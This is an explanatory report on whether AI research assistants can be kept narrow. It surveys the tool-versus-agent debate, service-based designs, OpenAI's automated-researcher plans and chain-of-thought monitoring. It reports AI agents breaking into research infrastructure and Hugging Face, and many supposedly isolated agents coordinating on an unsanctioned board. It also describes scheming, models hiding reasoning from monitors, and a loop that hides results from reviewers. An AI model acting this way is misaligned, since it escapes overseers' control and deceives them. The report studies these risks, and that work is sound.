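# Can AI research assistance stay narrow when research demands general reasoning?

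## What a research assistant does and what would make it narrow

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even where nobody can check. Alignment researchers now use AI systems daily, and many plans for making advanced AI safe rely on that help growing. But the assistant is itself an AI system, and may not be aligned. An assistant that cannot plan against the people it works for would be safer than one that can. The question is whether an AI system can provide this help without general reasoning.

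People want AI help with alignment research because they worry about the pace of AI development. AI companies already use their own models to build the next ones. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reported on an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year before, and that much of the acceleration came from human researchers who used models as assistants. If alignment research continues at the speed of unaided people, it will fall behind. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reaches the same conclusion in *Research acceleration* (2026), which says that the company cannot assume safety work will keep pace with capabilities, and that a system able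 to do AI research could also do alignment research. OpenAI had already made building such a helper its aim in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which supposed that "narrower" systems would be enough.

People use the same name for very different kinds of AI research assistance. The LessWrong forum's entry *AI-Assisted Alignment* covers everything from "weak tool AI" to original research by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work.

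Alignment pessimists, of whom the best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think present methods are very unlikely to succeed in aligning AI smarter than people. They doubt that AI can help because a system good enough to do the hard part of the research might already need aligning. In that case, researchers would have to solve alignment before they could use the system to help solve it. OpenAI also listed among the limitations of its 2022 plan that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous.

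### The range of research work

A research assistant here means an AI system that does part of the work of research, from one search or script up to a whole project. For example, a team might suspect that a chatbot flatters its users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The smallest job is to find papers that describe tests for it. A larger job is to write a script that puts a thousand questions to the chatbot and records the answers. A still larger one is to run an experiment that someone has already specified, such as making a particular change in training, repeating the test, and reporting both scores. If the flattery score falls but the chatbot now also contradicts users who are right, someone has to interpret the result, which could be a fault in the scoring or a real effect of the training. Someone then has to choose the next experiment. Someone also had to choose the original question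 and decide to spend the team's year on flattery rather than deception.

Each job leaves more decisions open than the one before, but is not necessarily harder. Running a specified experiment can take a month of difficult engineering, while choosing a question can take an afternoon.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a similar progression in the careers of the company's own engineers. A newcomer gets a broken export button to fix. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

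Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides the work more finely. Its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. (O*NET is a database of the tasks in about a thousand American jobs.) Epoch's staff rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far present AI automates it, though Epoch concedes that these ratings are quite subjective. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person directs and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, under supervision, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The list deliberately breaks down tasks that take research "taste" in more detail, because people disagree about those.

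Current systems are strongest in the lower and middle parts of the range. To test models on specified experiments, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

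In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents developed training methods to reduce deception, sycophancy and other known faults, and tests fixed in advance determined whether a method worked. The agents' best methods beat one-shot ideas from 28 researchers with safety experience, each of whom had up to eight hours. Because the people contributed only one-shot ideas, the result is weaker evidence about how agents compare with people on whole projects than it may seem.

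The evidence is thinner on choosing the next experiment. Anthropic collected 129 cases in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another Claude model judge whose next step was better. Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. These results are limited because the cases were selected for human error and the judge was a Claude model. Models did worse when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

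OpenAI has named two points on this range. Its "research intern", a goal OpenAI announced it had reached in September 2026, carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The "automated AI researcher" it hopes to build by March 2028 could set its own research questions (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch AI's phases and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That fits the role of an intern, but word counts are a poor measure of decisions because a decision can take few words.

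The levels are less separate than they look in a list. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that tasks with apparently clear criteria can contain many judgement calls about details.

### Four senses of "narrow"

Writers who hope for a narrow assistant and writers who think one is impossible often mean different things by "narrow." This report sorts these meanings into four senses, a classification that does not come from the sources it cites.

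A system is narrow in subject if it is competent in only one field. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example.

An assistant is narrow in assignment if people give it only small, well-specified tasks, whatever else it could do. For example, a company might use a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) only to repair export buttons.

A research assistant is narrow in means if it can act only through a few permitted channels. A model that can only return text to one reader, or only run code on a sealed-off computer with no internet connection, is narrow in means even if its task is to run a whole research programme.

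A research assistant is narrow in reasoning if it lacks the general ability to plan, model people and choose its own sub-goals. One example is a search engine that ranks papers by how closely their wording resembles a query. It works on any subject, from protein chemistry to Roman law, without forming plans.

A system can be narrow in one of these ways without being narrow in the others. A frontier model asked to fix a bug on a computer with an ordinary internet connection has a narrow assignment, but it still knows chemistry and law, can reach the outside world, and keeps whatever ability it has to plan and to predict people. Another system could conceivably know only computer security, yet form long plans within that field and anticipate what a defender will do. Few people would find that system reassuring, even though its subject is narrow, because its reasoning is not.

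An assistant's subject and reasoning are properties of the system itself. People decide its assignment and means, so limits on those are much easier to set and also much easier to lose. A manager can widen an assignment in one sentence. Limits on means last only as long as the barriers that enforce them, and a strong system may get past barriers that would contain a weak one. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran the closed environments for training, and reports that it restored the service only with significant additional restrictions.

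So when somebody proposes a narrow assistant, it helps to ask whether its reasoning, its assignment or its means would be narrow. The safety argument at the start of this section, that a system unable to plan against its users would be safer, is about narrow reasoning. Most of the arrangements people can make today limit the assistant's assignment and means.

### Planning, acting and hiding

Pessimists worry about strategic cognition, which is reasoning about how to bring about an outcome in the world, including which sub-goals to adopt and how others will react. Renaming a variable throughout a program doesn't require it. But a model uses strategic cognition when it puts one of two results at the top of a report because a reviewer who reads that result first will be less likely to ask about the other, even though the model's output is only text.

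Scheming means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. It requires a goal that the overseers do not share, and strategic cognition, because a schemer has to predict what its overseers will notice. Someone who wants an assistant with narrow reasoning is trying to remove the strategic cognition, whereas alignment is the attempt to remove the conflicting goal. The narrow approach is attractive because, if strategic cognition could be removed reliably, a good deal of alignment research might proceed before anybody had solved alignment.

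A tool returns an answer for a person to use, whereas an agent takes actions itself to reach a goal. With language models, the difference depends partly on the harness (which some sources call a scaffold), the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and decides what happens to its output. In a plain chat window, the model writes code and a person decides whether to run it. In an agent harness, which may use the same model, the software runs the code, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model indicates that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

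Anthropic says that until 2025 its staff copied short snippets from a chatbot into their editors. They then began using agents that edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they were using agents that ran code and delegated hours of work to other agents. Better models made the change worthwhile, but part of the change was a decision to let the software act on the models' output.

### How a time horizon measures a task

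Researchers mostly use the time horizon to compare the sizes of the tasks that different models can manage. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs a model in a harness six times on every task and checks the runs for cheating.

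Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve (a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length) to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs, the fitted chance of success has this form:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since the chance of success is one half at *t* = *h*, and *β* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). It is always shorter than the 50% horizon because the model succeeds more often on shorter tasks. For example, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of four hours and *β* = 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour.

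Both figures come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, and METR (2026) warns against treating them as independent measurements. Suppose the imaginary model improves on very long tasks, so that the curve flattens to *β* = 0.5 while the 50% point stays at four hours. The 80% horizon drops to fifteen minutes, even though the model has not become worse at any task. Neither figure is much use for work that needs near-certain success, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length.

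A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as how long a model can work alone. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon falls in that range, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

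For research assistance, the larger limitation is the choice of tasks. METR's standard set consists of self-contained, well-specified tasks that a computer can score, so it covers the lower and middle parts of the range from a paper search to a research question. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports. Models do worse on work that calls for judgement than on coding.

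Views on narrow assistance differ on three questions. The first is whether a model's skills are separable, so that developers could keep its ability to do research and leave out its ability to plan and to model people. The second is whether research can be divided so that people hand over parts that need no judgement and do the rest themselves. The third is whether carrying out a long task turns a tool into an agent that pursues goals.

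## The view that research assistants can be kept narrow

People who think an assistant can stay narrow disagree about what to limit. Holden Karnofsky wanted to limit what happens to its answers, Eric Drexler the size of its tasks, OpenAI the range of its skills, and Yoshua Bengio its capacity to have goals. They all expected the assistant to do difficult research, and most of the objections start from that expectation.

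### Software that shows its answer and stops

In 2012 Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In a part reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he objected that the institute took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. His model for the alternative was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

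Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two programs. Both first calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*, given a fixed body of data *D*. The agent then executes *A*. The tool displays *A* in a form people can follow, along with its likely intermediate effects and other high-scoring actions. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can write either program, and Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software allowed this separation. The tool is not instructed to maximise *P* through the display, so he saw no reason to expect the display to deceive anyone.

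Such a tool has limited means of acting, but its reasoning is not narrow, because its calculation is planning and Karnofsky wanted it to work on any subject. He also thought a general tool might help so much with research on the theory of safe AI that it would make the earlier theoretical work moot.

Karnofsky answered the objections he had already heard. If the tool needs more data, it can report what it would collect and why, and a person decides. Once a step has proved reliable, people can stop reviewing it. If the tool can improve its own code, programmers can let it run for a set number of rounds, after which it stops and leaves them with a better tool. Someone might still build an agent to gain power, but Karnofsky thought such a person was unlikely to apply a theory of safe agents either, so the remedy was security against reckless people.

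Karnofsky had described the tool as a loop that scores every possible action and reports the best. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) objects that this leaves out the shortcuts a planner needs, since even Google Maps does not check every route. On hard problems, finding the shortcuts is the research. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. It took fifteen years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People did this by working out the structure of the puzzle and inventing new algorithms. A tool that improved on their results would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

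Displaying the plan is no simpler. When Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the explanation that the protein will fold as predicted. The tool's owners will soon demand plans they can understand, and the program will then have to choose explanations by their predicted effect on the reader, which is strategic cognition again. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

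The two men then argued about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Karnofsky suggested computing a policy with a workable approximation of AIXI, printing it, and letting people ask "What will be its effect on X?" before they carried any of it out. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts by combining a huge set of programs that need not contain anything people would recognise, so there is nothing readable to print. Asking about effects is also a problem, because every action has countless effects and the program must know which ones people care about before it can leave out the rest. It might propose freeing up storage without mentioning that this means overwriting everyone's music collection.

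Karnofsky was not persuaded. He said that nobody can follow the raw calculations of Google Maps either, yet its map shows people what they need. Yudkowsky pointed to the winning entry in Netflix's film-recommendation contest, a blend of 107 algorithms whose output was far harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its builders had good ways to inspect it.

Yudkowsky's reply is strongest when people must rely on the tool's explanation. Anyone can check a 20-move solution to the Cube by turning the faces, and much coding work is similar. But someone reading a recommendation about which approach to alignment deserves the next five years has little to go on except the tool's own explanation. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman planner with readable reasoning was conceivable but hard to build, and that building one would take the same specialists as building a safe agent.

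*Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes a further problem. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses only resources they control. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most capable, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person can refuse, but they would be giving up the best plan, and they would lose more by refusing as the tool improves.

Karnofsky partly retreated from this view in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), and a longer companion document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons. He had guessed that AI researchers ignored the Singularity Institute because they had an argument like his. But when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the same worries famous, he saw no AI researcher make that argument. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system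 learns from rewards which actions work. It seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and modern neural networks made the inner workings of both hard to interpret. He still thought the tool had potential, but considered it more likely to prove infeasible than he had before. The silence of AI researchers is weak evidence about whether tools can work, but the point about training methods is much stronger and has held up well since.

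### The cost of leaving action to people

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that even a workable tool would lose to agents. Part of the case in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is about speed and rests on Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the time goes on a step that nobody can speed up, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by this factor:

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

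The factor stays below 1/*f*, however large *s* becomes. If a person accounts for half of the delay in a trading system, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. Similarly, a research team that spends a tenth of its time approving the assistant's next step can't become more than ten times faster by speeding up the rest of its work.

People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human partner's mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided games. The human role has since shrunk largely to preparing openings.

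Gwern's other argument matters more for research. A system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute, and what to measure next. A trial that can stop early often needs only a fraction of the subjects in a fixed design. A design that takes more measurements of whatever proves hard to estimate can gain 50% or more over one that divides them evenly. Gwern also offers a short proof that agents never do worse than tools, assuming they have enough data to learn when acting is useless. An agent can do whatever a tool does by only reporting, and it can do better where acting helps.

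That proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. Its use of "agent" is also very broad. Gwern counts a neural network as acting when it concentrates its computation on one part of an image. An adaptive trial chooses its next measurement without modeling the doctors who run it. A system could have a lot of this kind of agency and still reason narrowly.

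The argument about speed is harder to answer. Karnofsky's response to the race for power deals with someone who recklessly unleashes an agent, but not with many sensible teams that each drop one tedious approval because past reviews found no problems. His own suggestion that people skip reviews that have proved unnecessary describes how this would happen.

### Many services and no single agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, objected that studies of very capable AI usually treat it as a rational agent, an idea theorists first developed to model human decision makers. In the abstract, he proposes looking at how AI systems come about through research and development, and at the tasks they perform for people.

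Drexler's alternative is Comprehensive AI Services. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary describes a growing collection of specialised systems, each for a bounded task such as translation or medical diagnosis. In time the services also automate AI research, so AI could speed up its own development and surpass human abilities before anybody built a single general agent. Drexler still allows for agents. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI services*, he calls them "a class of service-providing products" that people can order for particular jobs but that progress does not depend on.

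In a project on flattery in chatbots, one service might search for papers, another write the script that asks the chatbot questions, a third retrain the chatbot, and a fourth look for errors in the scoring. Each gets an input, a budget and a stopping point, and can work without information about the project's purpose. The services are narrow in assignment, and a service is also narrow in subject if developers train it for a single job. The appeal is that the research need not be weaker, since the services together can be as capable as any agent and one can check another's work.

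The services are hard to combine. If the retrained chatbot flatters less but contradicts users who are right, someone or something has to interpret that result and commission the next experiment. If people do this, their speed limits how much faster the whole process can get, as Amdahl's law describes. If a service does it, that service needs judgement that the others didn't, and the collection may end up planning even though most of the services in it cannot.

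Defenders of the model can answer that planning can be a bounded service too. It receives a description of the project, returns a few candidate experiments, and stops, so nothing is left running that could pursue its own plan. This is a good answer if someone reads the candidates and can judge them. Otherwise the planning service amounts to Karnofsky's tool and has the same problem with explanations.

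Language models have also weakened this view, because a company can now offer translation, coding and literature search from one general model with different instructions. Services that look separate to a customer may therefore share all their abilities. Separation between copies can fail too. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

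In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says the agents in the incident respected a limit on manipulating people but took other actions that were plainly out of scope. Those agents had a much more open-ended task than Drexler's services would, so the case does not refute him. But it does show that it is easier to design workers to be separate than to keep them separate in practice.

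### OpenAI's "narrower" systems and what replaced them

OpenAI wrote in August 2022 that for alignment research it needed only "narrower" systems with human-level capabilities in the relevant domains, and that it expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or ones much smarter than people. This proposal mainly narrows the assistant's subject matter and caps its ability. It also narrows the assistant's means somewhat, since alignment research does not require unrestricted internet access and many of its tasks consist of reading and writing text or code.

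OpenAI's case also relied heavily on the claim that judging alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. OpenAI had some evidence for this from smaller tasks. People reviewing summaries found 50% more flaws on average when a model wrote critical comments for them, and the comments still helped when other people had deliberately written the summaries to be plausible but wrong. If research is similar, people can move from doing it to reviewing it, and OpenAI hoped eventually to hand over almost all of the intellectual labour to AI. However, people reviewing a summary can check it against the original text, and a new theory of alignment has no such text to check against.

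The 2022 plan is also in some tension with itself. It recommends language models because they come "preloaded" with knowledge about human values from the internet, but training on internet text is about as broad as training can get. The relevant domains also cover a lot of ground. A system that does alignment research as well as people do needs programming, mathematics, machine learning, and an understanding of how a deceptive model might fool its overseers. That last ability is the one a pessimist would most like to leave out, but limiting the system to the relevant domains wouldn't exclude it.

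OpenAI's partial answer was that language models straight out of pretraining on text were not independent agents and did not pursue goals of their own. That was a fair description in 2022, but companies have since trained their models much more heavily by reinforcement learning. Pachocki warns that with enough of this training on very difficult objectives, a model whose reasoning seems generally aligned can learn to bend that reasoning towards whatever achieves them.

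Within a year, OpenAI had dropped the word "narrower". Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a four-year project to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", using a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Jan Leike, who led the project with Ilya Sutskever, explained on the podcast AXRP that OpenAI would first train this researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023).

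The later plan kept only the earlier plan's limit on ability. "Roughly human-level" limits how capable the system would be, but not which subjects it could work on. The company now planned to rely on testing for safety. It would run automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious structure inside the model, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

By September 2026 the goal had become an automated AI researcher. Pachocki lists OpenAI's top priorities as building one, using it to work on the alignment problem, and finding ways to keep people involved. Alignment research was the whole job in 2023 and is now one use for a system that does AI research in general. His explanation is a competitive pressure very close to the one Gwern described. He believes that working towards self-improving AI is the only way to remain at the frontier, although he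 doubts that greatly accelerating the field is the right choice for researchers collectively.

Pachocki also says that OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematics research specifically, but does not give this priority because self-improving AI and automated alignment research seem more urgent. This offers only limited support for the view that assistants can be kept narrow, because specialising here means adding mathematical skill to a general model, not trying to train one without general abilities. The specialised model would keep whatever ability it has to plan and to predict people.

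OpenAI still gives its agents limited assignments. Fortune reports that people set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours. These limits exist partly because the agents can't yet manage more and partly because OpenAI prefers them, so they will probably loosen as the agents improve.

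OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring also preserves something of Karnofsky's readable tool. Current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI reads that text for signs of trouble. It has tried not to reward or punish the text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it out.

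### Fitting a model to safety research

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, thought the 2023 goal was a mistake. In *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), he warned that people whose main approach to alignment is to speed up alignment research with AI can lose sight of what they are speeding up. He wanted language models to help researchers who already had some other approach, and people to stay involved throughout.

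He started from a contrast in his own work. Models from early 2024 and before wrote useful code for him, and when the code was wrong he could keep pointing out problems until it ran. They were useless for the mathematical philosophy he does for a living, where they agreed with everything he said and repeated it back to him. Both activities turn loose descriptions into formal ones, so he doubted that difficulty alone explained the contrast. Part of the explanation might be a shortage of training text, which people could do something about.

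Demski proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers. The researcher would highlight a faulty passage in the model's answer and pick or write a correction. The system would then draft a general rule to prevent the fault and show examples of how the rule would change other answers, so the researcher could revise it before it took effect. He also suggested connecting models to proof-checking software. He wanted models to be more useful for safety research than for research that makes AI more capable, and he regarded that comparison as a safety measure in itself.

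The assistant Demski wanted would have narrow assignments, because people would direct it at each step. It would also lean towards one subject, but its reasoning would be as general as before. A commenter pointed out that people who plan data centres or study reinforcement learning would also like an AI that can collaborate on complex topics. On this view, Demski was proposing to build a generally useful system and hoping that the right people would use it first.

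Demski replied that feedback from safety researchers would improve the model mostly at what those researchers do, and that the project would keep checking whether this was true. He agreed that the feedback tools could serve any field, but thought this only somewhat worsened the existing problem of stopping models from helping with dangerous work. But he conceded that the proof software did raise the concern.

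Demski's reply depends on how far targeted training spreads, and one of his own observations weakens it. Anthropic had trained Claude to know some basic facts about itself, including that a technique called Constitutional AI had shaped it. In Demski's conversations, Claude then proposed Constitutional AI as the answer to whatever alignment problem he raised. As far as he could tell, nobody had intended this. A small amount of training had affected many conversations, and training on research habits could spread in the same way. Demski's evidence is anecdotal both for and against his reply, but researchers could test the proposal fairly directly by giving the same assistant to safety teams and capabilities teams and measuring how much each speeds up.

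### A predictor without goals

Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and he set up a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. The system has two parts. One generates theories to explain observations, and the other uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Both account for uncertainty. The system is meant to explain the world without acting in it, and without imitating or pleasing people.

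This proposal comes closer than the others to narrow reasoning, but it only partly achieves it, because a good predictor of the world also has to predict people. Bengio and his colleagues want to remove the system's tendency to pursue goals. Removing it would also prevent the system from adopting sub-goals of its own.

A research assistant has to suggest experiments, and a suggestion sounds like a plan. But a predictor can rank experiments without wanting any particular result. A standard way to do it is to calculate the expected information gain, which is how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. If *H*(*T*) is the present uncertainty about the theory, measured in bits, and *y* is a possible outcome of experiment *e*, then:

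gain(*e*) = *H*(*T*) − the average of *H*(*T* | *y*) over the outcomes that *e* might have

The ambiguous result in the flattery project could come from a scoring fault or a real effect of training. If the two are equally likely, there is one bit of uncertainty. Rescoring the answers by hand would identify the true cause nine times in ten, whichever it is. That would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, for an expected gain of about 0.53 bits. Running the same automatic test on more questions would give the same result under either explanation, so its expected gain is zero. The system reports both gains, and people decide whether rescoring by hand is safe and worth its cost.

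Before his exchange with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky had already attacked the idea of an AI that only answers questions. He argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose which knowledge to acquire and select from countless possible answers. Karnofsky found this vague and pointed out that much software searches well without behaving like an agent. Yudkowsky's argument applies more strongly to a system that directs its own learning than to one that works from data people give it.

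A more practical worry is the harness, the software that runs the predictor. It can prompt the predictor for the command most likely to produce a successful training run, execute that command, feed back the result and repeat. After a few hundred rounds, the two together have carried out a project that the predictor in effect planned. This can go badly even if the predictor has no goals. For example, if prompted for what would make the project look successful, it could correctly output that an unfavorable result should be hidden from the reviewer.

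Training on human writing also makes it harder to keep an assistant narrow, because people have goals and a model that predicts their words learns to reproduce goal-directed behaviour. Gwern had thought it mostly theoretical that a tool might contain something like an agent, until OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the broader claim that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not the developers want this.

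A defender of the predictor could argue that the people who wrote the question supply the goal in such a loop, that they can read the question, change it or stop asking, and that the predictor has no hidden aim that would give it a reason to resist or scheme. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest a use in which the designers fix the question in advance. The predictor estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

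Under these answers, the danger still comes mostly from whoever builds the loop, as it did in Karnofsky's 2012 account. They also assume that a system can become good enough at research by explaining data that other people have chosen. Gwern's argument about learning suggests that it would learn faster by running experiments itself. A team could run the experiments for it and return the results, but this would slow the system down to the team's speed.

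## The view that research needs general reasoning

Bengio's predictor would explain data that people collect for it. Many alignment pessimists think this leaves out too much of what researchers do, and that a system able to do the rest would have to reason generally. Their argument has four steps:

1. An open research question does not specify in advance which knowledge or methods will answer it.
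2. So whoever works on it must choose sub-goals, notice anomalies and drop approaches that fail.
3. These are the same skills that planning takes in any domain.
4. So a system able to do the research can also plan about its own situation, including about the people who oversee it.

No single writer sets out all four steps in this form, and people who hold the view defend different parts of it. If the view is right, an assistant for open-ended research cannot be limited to narrow reasoning, although people could still limit which tasks it is given and what it can use to do them.

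### Problems as hard as general intelligence

Søren Elverlin's *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* (2023) states the conclusion without the steps that lead to it. Elverlin judged OpenAI's 2022 plan against a management checklist for goals, which should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. He doubted that a "narrower" assistant was achievable, because people had called much easier problems than alignment research "AGI-complete" and general reasoning was widely thought necessary for research.

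A problem is AGI-complete if it is as hard as building general intelligence, so that any system able to solve it could also do the rest of what people do. The term is modeled on "NP-complete" from computer science. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Computer scientists prove that these conversions work, but nobody has shown how to convert arbitrary intellectual work into a task such as driving a car.

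When a reader asked which easier problems he meant, Elverlin said he had not seen a rigorous treatment of the concept. He listed some problems people had suggested: full self-driving, detecting objects in images, robust self-replicating machines, and robots that work alongside people. Object detection is a poor candidate, since narrow vision software could already do it. Driving is a better one. *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?* (2022) points out that existing systems could follow lanes and avoid obstacles, but a car on unrestricted roads also has to predict how other road users will react to one another.

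Predictions that a task will require general AI have often been wrong. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that AI had solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need.

Elverlin also argued, more modestly and without relying on the term, that OpenAI's plan works only if alignment research is easier for AI than any dangerous task, and he doubted that it would be. He offered to bet that AI would be able to drive from New York to San Francisco no later than three months after it could match the contribution of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His intuition was that a very well-trained chimpanzee might have a 0.1% chance of making the drive and no chance of writing the book, though he admitted that he could not give a strong reason for it. The comparison with a chimpanzee is doubtful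 because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which could make the book easier for them than the drive.

### Why a research goal cannot be a recipe

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argue more fully that open questions force a researcher to choose sub-goals and change course. They consider work on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Nobody has a recipe for curing cancer that lists every action, as a cake recipe can. People can only describe success, such as a treatment that removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed.

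The obstacles are unpredictable too. A researcher may lack a skill and have to learn it or find a way to do without it. Published results may conflict, and the researcher then has to decide which data to trust before choosing the next experiment. There is no limit to how many such obstacles could arise, so a system can't have memorised a response to each. It has to work out new strategies that still lead to the desired outcome.

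Gillen and Barnett call a system that works this way approximately consequentialist. Let *A* be its early actions, *S* the later state of the world, and *G* whether it has achieved its goal. A purely consequentialist goal then has this property:

*P*(*G* | *S*, *A*) = *P*(*G* | *S*)

Success at an outcome goal depends only on how the world turns out, whatever actions the system took. A rule such as "don't kill", by contrast, concerns the actions themselves. In the flattery project, "retrain the chatbot on these data and report both scores" prescribes actions, while "stop the chatbot flattering people without making it contradict users who are right" describes an outcome and leaves the method open.

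This reasoning is convincing for whole projects, but Gillen and Barnett are discussing a demanding kind of research. They define useful alignment research as a thirtyfold speedup in building a more powerful AI that people can confidently direct and that will not disempower humanity. They expect this to take new mathematics, large experiments and extensive engineering. They do not claim that the AI systems of 2024 were dangerously capable, and their argument does not cover an assistant that only runs specified experiments.

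The argument also only shows that someone on the project must choose sub-goals and change course, and a person could do that. The thirtyfold speed-up makes this difficult because, by Amdahl's law, people could keep less than a thirtieth of the original work. With a threefold speed-up, they could keep nearly a third.

### Red cars and blue cars

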